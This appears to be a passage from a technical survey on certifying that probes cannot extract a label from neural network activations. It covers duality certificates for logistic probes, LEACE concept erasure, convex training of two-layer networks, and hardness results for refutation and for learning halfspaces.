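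Bun and colleagues tighten this bound using the Rademacher complexity of F on the reference distribution, which may be much lower than the VC dimension suggests if the activations occupy only a small part of the space. If the complexity at sample size m is at most ε/16, then m plus a multiple of ln(1/δ)/ε² samples suffice. The tester first estimates the complexity from the data. If it is too high, the data can't come from the reference distribution, and the tester rejects. Otherwise, the sample represents P accurately with respect to the functions in F.

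In the other direction, if the complexity at size m is above 4ε, and m is at least a constant multiple of 1/ε², every tester needs at least a constant multiple of √m samples. For probes, the idea is to choose m activation vectors at random, give each a permanent label by coin flip, and use only those m pairs as the population. High complexity means some classifier in the family predicts these labels noticeably better than chance. But someone who draws far fewer than √m samples will probably never see the same vector twice, as in the birthday problem, and without repeats the permanent labels look exactly like fresh coin flips.

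The two results leave a quadratic gap, between √m and m. For linear classifiers the complexity is roughly √(d/m), which stays above 4ε = 0.2 until m reaches about 102,000. The lower result therefore requires a constant times 320 samples, while the VC bound requires a constant times 1.6 million.

Better proofs using Rademacher complexity alone can't close this gap, because each bound is nearly tight for some families. Testing against unions of k intervals on a line takes on the order of √k samples, while learning such a union takes on the order of k. Kong and Valiant's estimator similarly reduces the number of samples needed for linear predictors, but only with white activations or limits on β and the variances. Bun and colleagues leave open the exact number of samples needed, which is also an open problem for two related tasks, testable learning and PAC verification.

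The general testers are also inefficient to run, since they compute the largest deviation over every function in F. Nobody knows how to do that exactly for most families of neural probes.

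## Proving that no better probe exists in a family

For linear probes, researchers can prove how close training came to the best possible fit. An optimality certificate is a checkable proof that no member of the probe family V has a training loss below some value D. If training ended at a loss of T, that loss is at most T − D above the empirical minimum. When T − D is close to zero, poor optimization cannot explain a high training loss. Even when T − D is large, D can replace the empirical minimum in the upper bound on V-information, making the bound looser but still valid.

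### A floor for logistic regression

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label is a logistic regression. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and append a constant 1 to each activation vector x so that the weight vector w includes the bias. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^−z), where z = y(w · x). For any number α between 0 and 1,

$$\ln(1+e^{-z})\;\ge\;h(\alpha)-\alpha z,\qquad h(\alpha)=-\alpha\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

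The right-hand side is a straight line in z. It touches the loss curve at the point where α equals 1/(1 + e^z), which is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label, and lies below the curve everywhere else. We can choose a different α_i for each training example and average the inequalities. If V contains the probes whose weight vector has length at most B, then every probe in V satisfies

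$$\hat L(w)\;\ge\;D(\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(\alpha_i)-B\,\lVert g\rVert,\qquad g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i y_i x_i$$

because w · g cannot exceed B‖g‖. The search for the weights with the lowest loss is the primal problem, and the search for the α_i with the highest floor is the dual problem. The difference between the loss of a particular probe and the floor from a particular choice of α_i is the duality gap. At the best choices on both sides, the gap is zero.

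Many programs penalize large weights instead of limiting them. *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (2025) gives the primal and dual problems for logistic regression with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². With this penalty, the dual value is a lower bound on the loss plus the penalty, so a researcher who treats it as a lower bound on the loss alone will overstate that bound. Subtracting λB²/2 from the dual value gives a valid lower bound on the loss for probes with weights of length at most B, but putting the same α_i into D(α) gives a bound that is at least as high.

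The probabilities that the trained probe gave to the wrong labels are good values for the α_i. With these values, g is minus the gradient of the loss, and the gap simplifies to B‖g‖ − w · g, which takes one pass over the data to compute. Optimization researchers call it the Frank–Wolfe gap, after an algorithm that uses it, and *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) identifies it as a special case of the duality gap. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) points out that certificates of this type work no matter which optimizer found the weights.

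Suppose a layer has a single unit x, which equals +1 or −1. The two labels are equally common, and the label matches x in 75% of the training examples. V contains the probes with score wx, where the weight w is between −2 and 2. The table shows the loss and the floor, in nats, at four points during training.

| Weight w | Training loss | Floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
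| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.408 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.019 |
| 1.099 (ln 3) | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |

At w = 0.5 the probe is far from trained, but the floor already proves that no probe in V improves on the baseline by more than 0.693 − 0.408 = 0.285 nats on this sample. At w = 1 the limit is 0.149 nats, close to the true maximum improvement of 0.131 nats.

A flat training curve is no substitute for this calculation. For arbitrary α_i, the gap is the average distance between the loss and the straight lines at the probe's own values of z, plus B‖g‖ − w · g. *Fenchel-Young Duality Gaps* (2026) proves a similar split for a wide class of losses. Neither term can be negative, so the gap is zero only if both terms are zero. Taking the α_i from the probe makes the first term zero even before training, so a zero first term does not prove that no better probe exists. *Acceleration of Generalized Conditional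 Gradient Methods* (2026) warns of the same mistake with part of its own gap, which is zero whenever two of the algorithm's points coincide, even away from the solution.

The gradient formula also depends on convexity. In the earlier network with two dead hidden units, the gradient is zero for every weight, so B‖g‖ − w · g would be zero too, even though the family contains much better networks.

If V has no weight limit, the floor is valid only when g is exactly zero, since otherwise a long enough w could make w · g as large as we like. In the toy table, where the label is the exclusive-or of two bits, setting every α_i to 1/2 makes g zero. The average of h(1/2) is ln 2, or 1 bit, so by the dual form of the earlier convexity argument, no linear probe of any size has a loss below 1 bit on the four rows.

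When a linear probe can separate the training labels perfectly, g is zero only if every α_i is zero, and the floor is then zero too. The linear probes in *The WMDP Benchmark* could probably separate their training labels perfectly, so a certificate could not have supported their negative result.

### A bound that needs no training

Setting every α_i to 1/2 gives ln(1 + e^−z) ≥ ln 2 − z/2. These α_i don't depend on the data, so we can average the inequality over the whole population instead of a sample. With balanced labels the baseline is ln 2, and therefore

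$$I_V(X\to Y)\;\le\;\frac{B}{2}\,\big\lVert\mathbb E[yx]\big\rVert\ \text{nats}$$

The probe's bias drops out, because a constant times y averages zero. So x no longer needs the appended 1, B limits only the other weights, and the bias can be any size. The vector 𝔼[yx] is the covariance between the label and the activations, and it equals half the difference between the mean activation vectors of the two classes. In the first row of the last table, the covariance is 0.5 and B is 2, so the bound is 0.5 nats.

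In practice a researcher has only the sample average of yx, whose length may be smaller than that of 𝔼[yx]. Suppose every activation vector has length 1, and let u be the unit vector in the direction of 𝔼[yx]. The population fixes u before anyone draws the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of y(u · x), which lies between −1 and 1 on each example. The sample average of yx is at least as long as its component along u. With probability at least 1 − δ,

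$$\big\lVert\mathbb E[yx]\big\rVert\;\le\;\Big\lVert\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i\Big\rVert+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.0245, regardless of the number of dimensions. If the labels are fair coin flips, the sample average typically has a length of about 1/√n = 0.01, so the right-hand side is about 0.0345.

| Weight limit B | Most a perfect probe could extract (nats) | Sampling margin (nats) | Upper bound for noise labels (nats) |
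|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.122 | 0.172 |

With B = 1, the activations can shift a probe's score by at most 1. Even a perfect signal would then give only ln 2 − ln(1 + e^−1) = 0.380 nats, and the bound is less than 5% of that. With B = 10, a perfect signal would let a probe extract nearly the whole label, but the bound rules out only extracting more than a quarter of it. Lowering the B = 10 bound to the B = 1 bound would take 100 times as many examples, or one million.

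### Equal class means

If the covariance is exactly zero, the bound is zero for every B, so even unrestricted linear probes extract nothing. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove a more general version of this result for any number of classes. Their theorem requires that the activations have a finite mean and that every class has a probability above zero. The probe computes the scores Wx + b with no limit on W or b, and the loss must be non-negative and convex in those scores, as log loss after a softmax is. Under these conditions the following statements are equivalent:

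- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any such loss.
- Every class has the same mean activation vector.
- Every activation coordinate has zero covariance with the indicator of every class.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

The proof that equal class means suffice uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each class, a probe's average loss is therefore at least its loss on the class mean. If all the class means are the same vector, replacing each activation vector with its class mean gives every example the same scores, so the probe cannot beat the best constant predictor.

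For the converse, suppose no linear probe beats the best constant under log loss. Then the gradient of the expected loss with respect to W is zero at W = 0, and computing that gradient shows that the class means are equal. Log loss alone is enough for this direction, so linear probes have zero V-information about a label exactly when its class means are equal.

Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to remove a label from activations. Their method, LEACE, whitens the activations, projects out the directions that covary with the label, and then reverses the whitening. Among affine maps that equalize the class means, it changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no label it removes a single direction, whereas the iterative projections in *Null It Out* needed many rounds. Belrose and colleagues report that for 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, an early language model,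 LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left accuracy above the majority baseline.

A proof for one layer doesn't carry over to the next, because the computation between layers is nonlinear. A later layer could, for example, compute the product term that makes the exclusive-or readable to a linear probe. To remove a label from a whole model, Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE at the first layer, recompute the second layer from the edited activations, fit LEACE there, and repeat this for each later layer. Removing part-of-speech tags from LLaMA 7B this way raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

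The theorem is about population means, but LEACE equalizes the means of the sample used to fit it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee therefore doesn't automatically extend to new data. They also note that an optimally trained logistic probe must give a constant output on the fitting sample, so it scores at chance there by construction, and that score is not evidence that the erasure succeeded.

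Even with 10,000 new examples of length 1, a researcher can show only that 𝔼[yx] is shorter than about 0.035, not that it is zero. A linear probe with very large weights could still exploit a small remaining covariance. Measured means alone therefore let us limit what probes with bounded weights can extract, but they don't let us show that unrestricted linear probes extract nothing.

### Zero information at 90% accuracy

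A linear classifier can beat chance even when the V-information for linear probes is zero. Suppose a layer has one unit, x. For examples with label +1, x is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. For label −1, the signs are reversed. Both class means are zero, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so by the theorem no linear probe has an expected log loss below ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A classifier that predicts +1 whenever x is positive is still right 90% of the time.

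A probe with weight w has a score of wx. Raising w slightly above zero improves the prediction on 90% of the examples but worsens it nine times as much on each of the other 10%. At w = 0.1 the loss is 0.9 × 0.644 + 0.1 × 1.241 = 0.704 nats, and at w = 1 it is 1.182 nats. The best weight is zero, so the best probe doesn't use the signal in x.

Capping the probe's output probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9 changes the result. With a large w, the capped probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 in 90% of cases and 0.1 in the rest. Its loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so the capped family extracts at least 0.531 bits from the same unit. Neither the theorem nor the duality certificate applies to capped probes, because a loss that stops rising at some point is not convex in the score. If a researcher caps a probe to obtain a sampling bound and then certifies it with logistic regression,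 the bound applies to the capped family but the certificate applies only to the uncapped one.

A linear classifier can beat chance even when balanced classes have equal means, but high accuracy requires unusual activations. In this case, the score s of any linear classifier satisfies 𝔼[ys] = 0, so if the classifier is right in a fraction a of cases, the average size of its score must be a/(1 − a) times as large when it is wrong as when it is right. An accuracy of 90% requires a ratio of 9, and 99% requires 99, so near-perfect accuracy depends on extreme outliers. But 60% accuracy requires a ratio of only 1.5, which is quite possible in ordinary activations.

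Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT by training logistic regressions to recover gender, and reported that they did no better than chance. Those classifiers would probably have missed a signal like the one above, because logistic regression tends toward a constant prediction when the class means are equal. Searching directly for the most accurate linear classifier would be a better test, but it is computationally hard.

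Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, also warn that low V-information doesn't imply low accuracy, but their example doesn't quite establish this. They describe a linear probe that always gives the right label a probability of 1/2 + Δ. Its accuracy is perfect, but its loss is close to ln 2 when Δ is small. Multiplying the probe's weights by a large number would bring the loss close to zero, so the V-information for unrestricted linear probes would be the full bit. The example works if the family limits the weights. For unrestricted probes, it needs a signal that no rescaling can exploit, as with the values 1 and −9.

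AUROC has the same problem. He and colleagues point out that a linear score can have an informative AUROC even when the class means are equal. In the example, x itself ranks a random positive example above a random negative one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but a fitted logistic probe outputs a constant, so its AUROC is 0.5.

### Equal means overall and unequal means within groups

Equal means across a whole population also do not guarantee that linear probes will fail within part of it. He et al. studied embeddings (activation vectors that a hospital might share) of chest X-rays. The task was to diagnose a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. After LEACE equalized the means for patients with and without tubes, classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

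Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable if the embeddings are to stay useful for diagnosis. Suppose tubes were undetectable within each diagnosis, so that patients with a collapsed lung had the mean vector m₁ and the others m₀, with or without a tube. Let π₁ be the share of collapsed lungs among patients with a tube, and π₀ the share among those without. The overall means of the tube and no-tube groups would then differ by

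$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

Tubes and collapsed lungs tend to occur together, so π₁ and π₀ differ. The overall means can therefore be equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear probe can predict the diagnosis better than a constant. An eraser that equalizes the overall means must either remove the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave tubes linearly detectable within at least one diagnosis.

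An audit of unlearning can have the same problem. Even if the class means are equal when questions on many topics are pooled, the label may still be easy to read within one topic. A researcher who cares about individual topics has to certify each one separately, with fewer examples and a wider margin for each.

### A second classifier on top of the first

A linear classifier that sorts guarded activations into several other classes can also leak the label through the class it picks. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with two activation coordinates, where the hidden label has one value in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants and the other value in the remaining two. This is the exclusive-or again, and a linear probe extracts nothing about the label. But a linear classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant by using the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1)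 and picking the class with the highest score. A second linear classifier then recovers the label perfectly from the chosen class.

Each classifier is linear, but the step between them, which picks the highest score, is not. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this construction works whenever linear boundaries divide the activations into regions in which all examples share a label. With enough classes, some classifier's choice then carries nearly the full bit about a yes-or-no label.

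Their theorem for two intermediate classes covers probes that output one of two fixed probabilities, depending on which side of a boundary the activations fall. If such probes extract less than ε of information from the activations, they also extract less than ε from the class that a two-class linear classifier assigns to those activations. This is because applying one threshold to the result of another gives a rule that a single threshold could have produced.

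Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT's vectors for short biographies, after an erasure method had left linear classifiers of gender at most two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority gender. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed little about gender. But when they trained the two stages together to predict gender, four to eight intermediate classes were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. The combined classifier is in effect a small neural network with four to eight hidden units, so its success is further evidence that gender was still present in nonlinear form.

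The result matters for language models because their output layer is also a linear classifier, with one class for every word in the vocabulary. This layer can recover linearly erased information because the word it predicts may depend on the erased label in a way that no linear probe for the label can detect. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, earlier work had assumed that such recovery was impossible.

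### Two-layer networks

Covering neural probes requires a floor under the loss of every network in the family. A two-layer network has the score

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,\,u_j\cdot x)$$

where the vectors u_j and the numbers a_j are trainable. The loss isn't convex in these weights, but the straight line ln 2 − z/2 still lies below the loss, whatever produces z. Let V contain the networks whose total weight, the sum of |a_j|‖u_j‖ over the hidden units, is at most B. With balanced labels,

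$$I_V(X\to Y)\;\le\;\frac B2\max_{\lVert u\rVert\le1}\Big|\mathbb E\big[y\max(0,u\cdot x)\big]\Big|$$

This holds for any number of hidden units, because the network's average of yf(x) is a weighted sum of the averages for single units. In the toy problem, with the two bits coded as ±1, the covariance between x and y is zero. But a unit with u = (1, 1)/√2 responds only when both bits are 1. This unit attains the maximum, √2/4 = 0.354, so the bound is 0.177 nats for B = 1.

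The maximum is hard to compute. For linear probes it was the length of a single vector, but here we have to search over all possible hidden units, and that search isn't convex. On a sample, an exact search is possible because each hidden unit is active on some examples and outputs zero on the others. Once we fix which examples activate the unit, its output on them is linear in its weights, so we could solve a convex problem for every such pattern and take the best result.

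Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, turn this idea into an exact method for training the whole network. Their convex program has two weight vectors for each activation pattern, one for units that raise the score and one for units that lower it, and constraints that keep each vector consistent with its pattern. They use squared loss with a penalty on the squared weights, and extend the result to other convex losses. If the network has enough hidden units, the program has the same minimum as the ordinary training objective. The number of units needed depends on the data and is at most one more than the number of examples.

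A narrower network cannot go below that minimum, though it may not reach it, so the program's dual gives a valid lower bound for every width. As with logistic regression, this bound applies to the loss plus the penalty, so bounding the loss alone requires a limit on the weights.

In the toy problem, with a constant input added for the biases, the four rows have three coordinates and allow 14 activation patterns. No single unit can produce the other two of the 16 conceivable patterns, which are exclusive-or and its opposite. The program then has 84 variables and 112 inequalities. A laptop can solve it almost at once, and the solution would show that a better network exists than the one with two dead units. The table uses Pilanci and Ergen's formulas for 1,000 training examples.

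| Activation dimensions | Activation patterns | Variables | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 million |
| 3 | 999,002 | 6 million | 2 billion |
| 4 | 332 million | 2.7 billion | 665 billion |
| 10 | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

For activations with 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 examples can generally have any of 2^1,000, or about 10^301, patterns. A researcher could reduce this number by first compressing the activations to three dimensions, but the proof would then cover only networks that read those three dimensions.

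Pilanci and Ergen's method is nevertheless a large improvement for wide networks on low-dimensional data. The earlier exact algorithm from *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) tries combinations of patterns for all the hidden units at once, and its running time grows as 2^m n^(dm) for m units, n examples and d dimensions. With 10 units, 1,000 examples and 3 dimensions, that is about 10^93 steps. The limit for Pilanci and Ergen's method is d³r³(n/r)^(3r), where r is the number of independent dimensions, or about 4 × 10^25 steps for the same data at any width. This is a worst-case figure, but it is still far too many steps to run.

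The exponential growth with dimension is probably unavoidable. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* notes that no exact algorithm can avoid it unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt this. Pilanci and Ergen add that the obstacle exists even with two hidden units. These results concern the hardest possible data, so a particular layer might be easier, but someone would have to find a proof for that layer.

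Pilanci and Ergen also suggest solving a smaller program with a random selection of patterns, and report that it often finds better networks than ordinary training does. This is useful for a lower bound on V-information, but it doesn't provide a floor on the full program's minimum, because leaving out patterns removes networks from the search and can only raise the minimum. The smaller program's dual doesn't provide a floor either, because it lacks the constraints for the missing patterns.

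### Families small enough to enumerate

If V is small enough, a researcher can fit or test every member without any theory of neural networks. Sparse probes, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used to study individual neurons, are a natural candidate. Suppose a linear probe may read any k of a layer's 4,096 units. Each choice of units gives a small logistic regression, with a duality certificate that sets a floor on its loss. The lowest of these floors holds for the whole family. The table assumes that one fit takes a millisecond.

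| Units read | Choices of units | Time on one processor core | Time on 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 4 seconds | under 1 second |
| 2 | 8.4 million | 2.3 hours | 8 seconds |
| 3 | 11.4 billion | 132 days | 3.2 hours |
| 4 | 11.7 trillion | 371 years | 136 days |

Searching all three-unit probes is therefore feasible for one layer, but searching all four-unit probes would be a major project. The sparse family also needs less data than the full linear family because it overfits less. With 10,000 examples and pure noise labels, the best of the 11.4 billion three-unit probes lowers the training loss by about 0.0025 nats at most, while an unrestricted linear probe on all 4,096 units would lower it by about d/(2n) = 0.2 nats. However, a failed search over three-unit probes does not rule out a signal spread thinly over hundreds of units.

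Neural probes also form a finite family if each weight can take only a few values. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and biases has nine weights. If each is −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 networks, including some that compute the exclusive-or. A computer can evaluate them all in well under a second, and the lowest loss it finds is the empirical minimum, so there is no gap to certify.

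The number of networks to test grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose 1,000 machines each test a million networks per second. In a day they can test 8.6 × 10^13 networks, which is enough to try every setting of 29 three-valued weights. A network with two hidden units and 12 inputs has that many weights.

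## The computational cost of certifying absence

Testing every member of a family takes too long once the members have more than a few dozen weights, even with plenty of data for an upper bound. A faster test would have to decide, without trying every member, whether any of them can predict the label. Theorists call this task refutation, and it is about as hard as building a good predictor.

### Structure or noise

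Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, define refutation for a family C of classifiers that answer +1 or −1. A refuter receives m activation vectors with their labels and outputs either "structure" or "noise". The activations come from one fixed distribution, and the refuter must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If some classifier c in C has a correlation 𝔼[c(x)y] of at least δ with the label y, the refuter outputs "structure" with probability at least 2/3.
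- **Soundness.** If the labels are fair coin flips, the refuter outputs "noise" with probability at least 2/3.

A correlation of δ means an accuracy of 1/2 + δ/2, so δ = 0.1 corresponds to 55%. A claim of absence depends on the completeness condition, which makes the output "noise" unlikely when C contains a classifier that accurate. A single run can still be wrong with probability up to 1/3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over 54 runs on fresh samples reduces that probability to below 5%.

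Bun and colleagues' testers separate the same two cases, but Kothari and Livni also limit the running time. With unlimited time, a refuter can compute the highest correlation any member of C reaches on the sample, and the Rademacher complexity of C determines how many examples it needs. An efficient refuter, whose running time is polynomial in the problem size, may need many more examples.

### From a learner to a refuter

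An agnostic learner for C outputs a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the lowest in C, whatever the labels are. To turn it into a refuter, a researcher trains it on half the examples, measures the correlation between its classifier and the labels on the other half, and outputs "structure" if the correlation exceeds a threshold.

This is an ordinary probing experiment, except that the learner comes with a guarantee. If the learner's classifier does badly on new data, every classifier in C must do nearly as badly.

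Kothari and Livni run the learner with ε = δ/4. If it needs S examples at that accuracy, the refuter needs 2S + 128/δ², or 2S + 12,800 when δ = 0.1. Their threshold of δ/2 is slightly too high. An error rate ε above the best lowers the correlation by 2ε, so the learner's classifier may have a true correlation of only δ/2 and miss the threshold by chance about half the time. A threshold of δ/4 fixes the proof. With 64/δ² test examples, the standard deviation of the measured correlation is at most δ/8, so the new threshold is at least two standard deviations from the true correlation in both cases.

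### From a refuter to a learner

The other direction is more surprising, because a refuter outputs a single word rather than a classifier. Kothari and Livni obtain predictions from it by replacing the real labels with coin flips one at a time. The probability that the refuter outputs "structure" is at least 2/3 when all the labels are real and at most 1/3 when all are random, so at least one of the m replacements must lower it by 1/(3m) or more. This is called a hybrid argument, because the samples in between have a mix of real and random labels.

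Suppose m is 3 and the probabilities are as follows.

| Labels replaced by coin flips | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "structure" | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The second replacement causes the largest drop, 0.25. To predict the label of a new activation vector, we put it in second place, between an example with a coin-flip label and one with a real label. We then run the refuter twice, once with the vector labelled +1 and once with it labelled −1. If the refuter outputs "structure" for only one label, we guess that label, and otherwise we guess at random. A coin flip gives the right label half the time, so the drop of 0.25 is half the difference between how often the right and wrong labels produce "structure". That difference is therefore 50 percentage points, which makes the guess correct 75% of the time.

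In general, the accuracy is 1/2 plus the drop. The proof guarantees a drop of only 1/(3m), so a refuter that uses 10,000 examples might yield a predictor that is 50.0033% accurate. Boosting strengthens such a weak learner by running it many times on altered data and combining the results. Kothari and Livni use a form of boosting that alters only the labels, because the refuter's guarantee holds for only one distribution of activations.

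The final classifier has an error rate within δ + ε of the best in C. Ignoring constant factors, Kothari and Livni calculate that the method needs m³/ε² examples and m²/ε² times the refuter's running time. For m = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ examples and 4 × 10¹⁰ runs of the refuter. The true number of examples may be higher. They compare candidate positions for the new vector on about log m examples, but detecting an advantage as small as 1/(3m) can take about m² examples. That would raise the total to roughly m⁴/ε² examples, still a fixed power of m.

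An efficient test for absence that works for every label on the given distribution of activations would therefore give us an efficient extractor. If no efficient extractor exists for a family, as with well-encrypted messages, then no such test exists either.

The exclusive-or from the toy table gives a simple example. Suppose a layer has n binary units, and the label is the exclusive-or of an unknown subset of them, with the label flipped at random in 10% of examples. Without the flips, a computer can find the subset quickly by solving a system of equations. With them, finding the subset is the noisy parity problem. *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) calls this a notorious open problem. The best algorithm it cites takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, or roughly 10¹⁰³ for 4,096 units if we ignore constants. An efficient refuter for exclusive-ors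 would lead to an efficient solution to the noisy parity problem.

An audit usually needs an even more demanding test, because real labels often correlate slightly with something in the activations. Kothari and Livni note that testing can be harder than learning when the test must also treat such small correlations as noise.

### The most accurate linear classifier

The earlier example of a 90% accurate classifier with zero V-information raised the problem of bounding the accuracy of every linear classifier. A linear classifier is also called a halfspace, because it gives one label to each side of a flat boundary. If some halfspace classifies every training example correctly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, but the problem becomes hard if even the best halfspace misclassifies a few examples.

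Feldman and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some halfspace is right on 99%. Another group independently proved this for data in which every coordinate is 0 or 1. In *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017) showed that the problem stays hard even if the classifier can also use products of coordinates, by taking the sign of a polynomial of any fixed degree.

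These proofs restrict the form of classifier the algorithm may return. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) covers algorithms that may return any classifier, and relies on a different assumption, which concerns K-XOR formulas. A K-XOR formula is a list of equations, each giving the exclusive-or of K out of n unknown bits. If the equations are random and the list is long, the best assignment of bits satisfies only about half of them. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a list from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations.

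The table gives the thresholds for N examples in n dimensions. The constants ε and η can be as small as we like, and c can be any positive number.

| Result | Accuracy of the best halfspace | What no efficient algorithm can always find | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | 1 − ε | A halfspace with accuracy 1/2 + ε | P ≠ NP |
| Feldman and colleagues | 1 − 2^(−√log N) | A halfspace with accuracy 1/2 + 2^(−√log N) | NP problems need more than quasi-polynomial time |
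| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 1 − ε | A fixed-degree polynomial classifier with accuracy above 1/2 + ε | P ≠ NP |
| Daniely | 1 − η | Any classifier with accuracy 1/2 + 1/nᶜ | Random K-XOR formulas are hard to refute |

*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) reaches a conclusion similar to Daniely's from the better-understood assumption that finding short vectors in lattices is hard. The best efficient algorithms that Daniely cites beat chance only when the best halfspace in n dimensions has an error rate of at most about log(n)/n, which is roughly 0.2% for 4,096 dimensions.

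The result of Bhattacharyya and colleagues also suggests that some data sets have no short certificate of absence. In their hard cases, an algorithm must distinguish data on which some halfspace is 99% accurate from data on which every halfspace is close to 50% accurate. If every data set of the second kind had a short, quickly checkable certificate that no halfspace reaches 99%, every unsatisfiable logical formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. NP would then equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

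Duality certificates for logistic regression escape this result because they bound log loss, which is convex, and not accuracy.

### Learners that check their own assumptions

Halfspaces are easier to learn if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. But an upper bound that depends on this assumption may be wrong if the assumption is false, and no finite sample can establish that high-dimensional data are close to Gaussian in every respect. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) proposed testable learning to get around this problem.

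A testable learner either rejects the data or returns a classifier. Any classifier it returns has, with high probability, an error rate within ε of the best in the family, even if the activations are not Gaussian. If the activations are Gaussian, the learner must return a classifier with high probability.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's learner for halfspaces checks only the properties of the data that its proof requires. It averages products of a few coordinates, such as x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃, and compares the averages with those of a Gaussian distribution. If they match, some low-degree polynomial approximates each halfspace well. The learner can then classify by fitting a low-degree polynomial to the labels.

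The guarantee lets us use a poor score to put an upper bound on the accuracy of every linear classifier. Suppose the learner accepts the data with ε = 0.1, and its classifier is wrong on 49% of 10,000 new examples. The Hoeffding margin is 1.2 points, so the classifier's true error rate is at least 47.8% at 95% confidence. Subtracting ε shows that the best halfspace has an error rate of at least 37.8%, so no linear classifier is more than 62.2% accurate, apart from the small chance that the learner failed. By the earlier conversion from accuracy to information, linear probes with scores capped at ±4.6 extract at most 4.6 × 0.122 = 0.56 nats, out of a possible 0.69.

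Even this loose bound takes far too many steps to compute. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's learner needs about n^(1/ε⁴) steps in n dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, and they report that later work reduced this to n^(1/ε²). With n = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the reduced figure is 4,096¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶¹. Accepting a larger ε does not help much. At ε = 0.5 the exponent is only 4, but the guarantee is worthless because random guessing already has an error rate of 50%.

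A much faster method is unlikely. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* concludes, under its lattice assumption, that any algorithm with the same guarantee on Gaussian data needs nearly as much time, with a running-time exponent of about 1/ε^(2−β) for any β above zero.

*An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) gives two polynomial-time variants, both for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The first guarantees an error rate of at most a constant times that of the best halfspace, plus ε. If the constant were 10 and ε were 0.01, a learned classifier with a true error rate of 47.8% would imply only that the best halfspace has an error rate of at least 4.7%, so a linear classifier with 90% accuracy could still exist.

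Their second variant comes within ε of the best error rate but assumes Massart noise, in which a halfspace generates the labels and an adversary flips each one with probability at most η < 1/2. This variant cannot show absence, because it assumes that a halfspace predicts the labels better than chance. Coin-flip labels correspond to η = 1/2, and the learner's running time grows without limit as η approaches 1/2.

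An ordinary linear probe trained on log loss has a weaker guarantee than the first variant, even on Gaussian data. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) cites a proof that minimizing this type of convex loss cannot guarantee an error rate within any constant multiple of the best error rate, opt. The factor must grow at least as fast as √log(1/opt).

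For some families, checking the assumption takes far more computation than using it. A monotone classifier's answer never changes from yes to no when a unit switches on. If all settings of n binary units are equally likely, an ordinary learner for monotone classifiers takes about 2^√n steps for a fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that every testable learner needs a number of steps exponential in n. Ignoring constants, for 100 units the ordinary learner takes about a thousand steps and a testable learner takes about 10³⁰.

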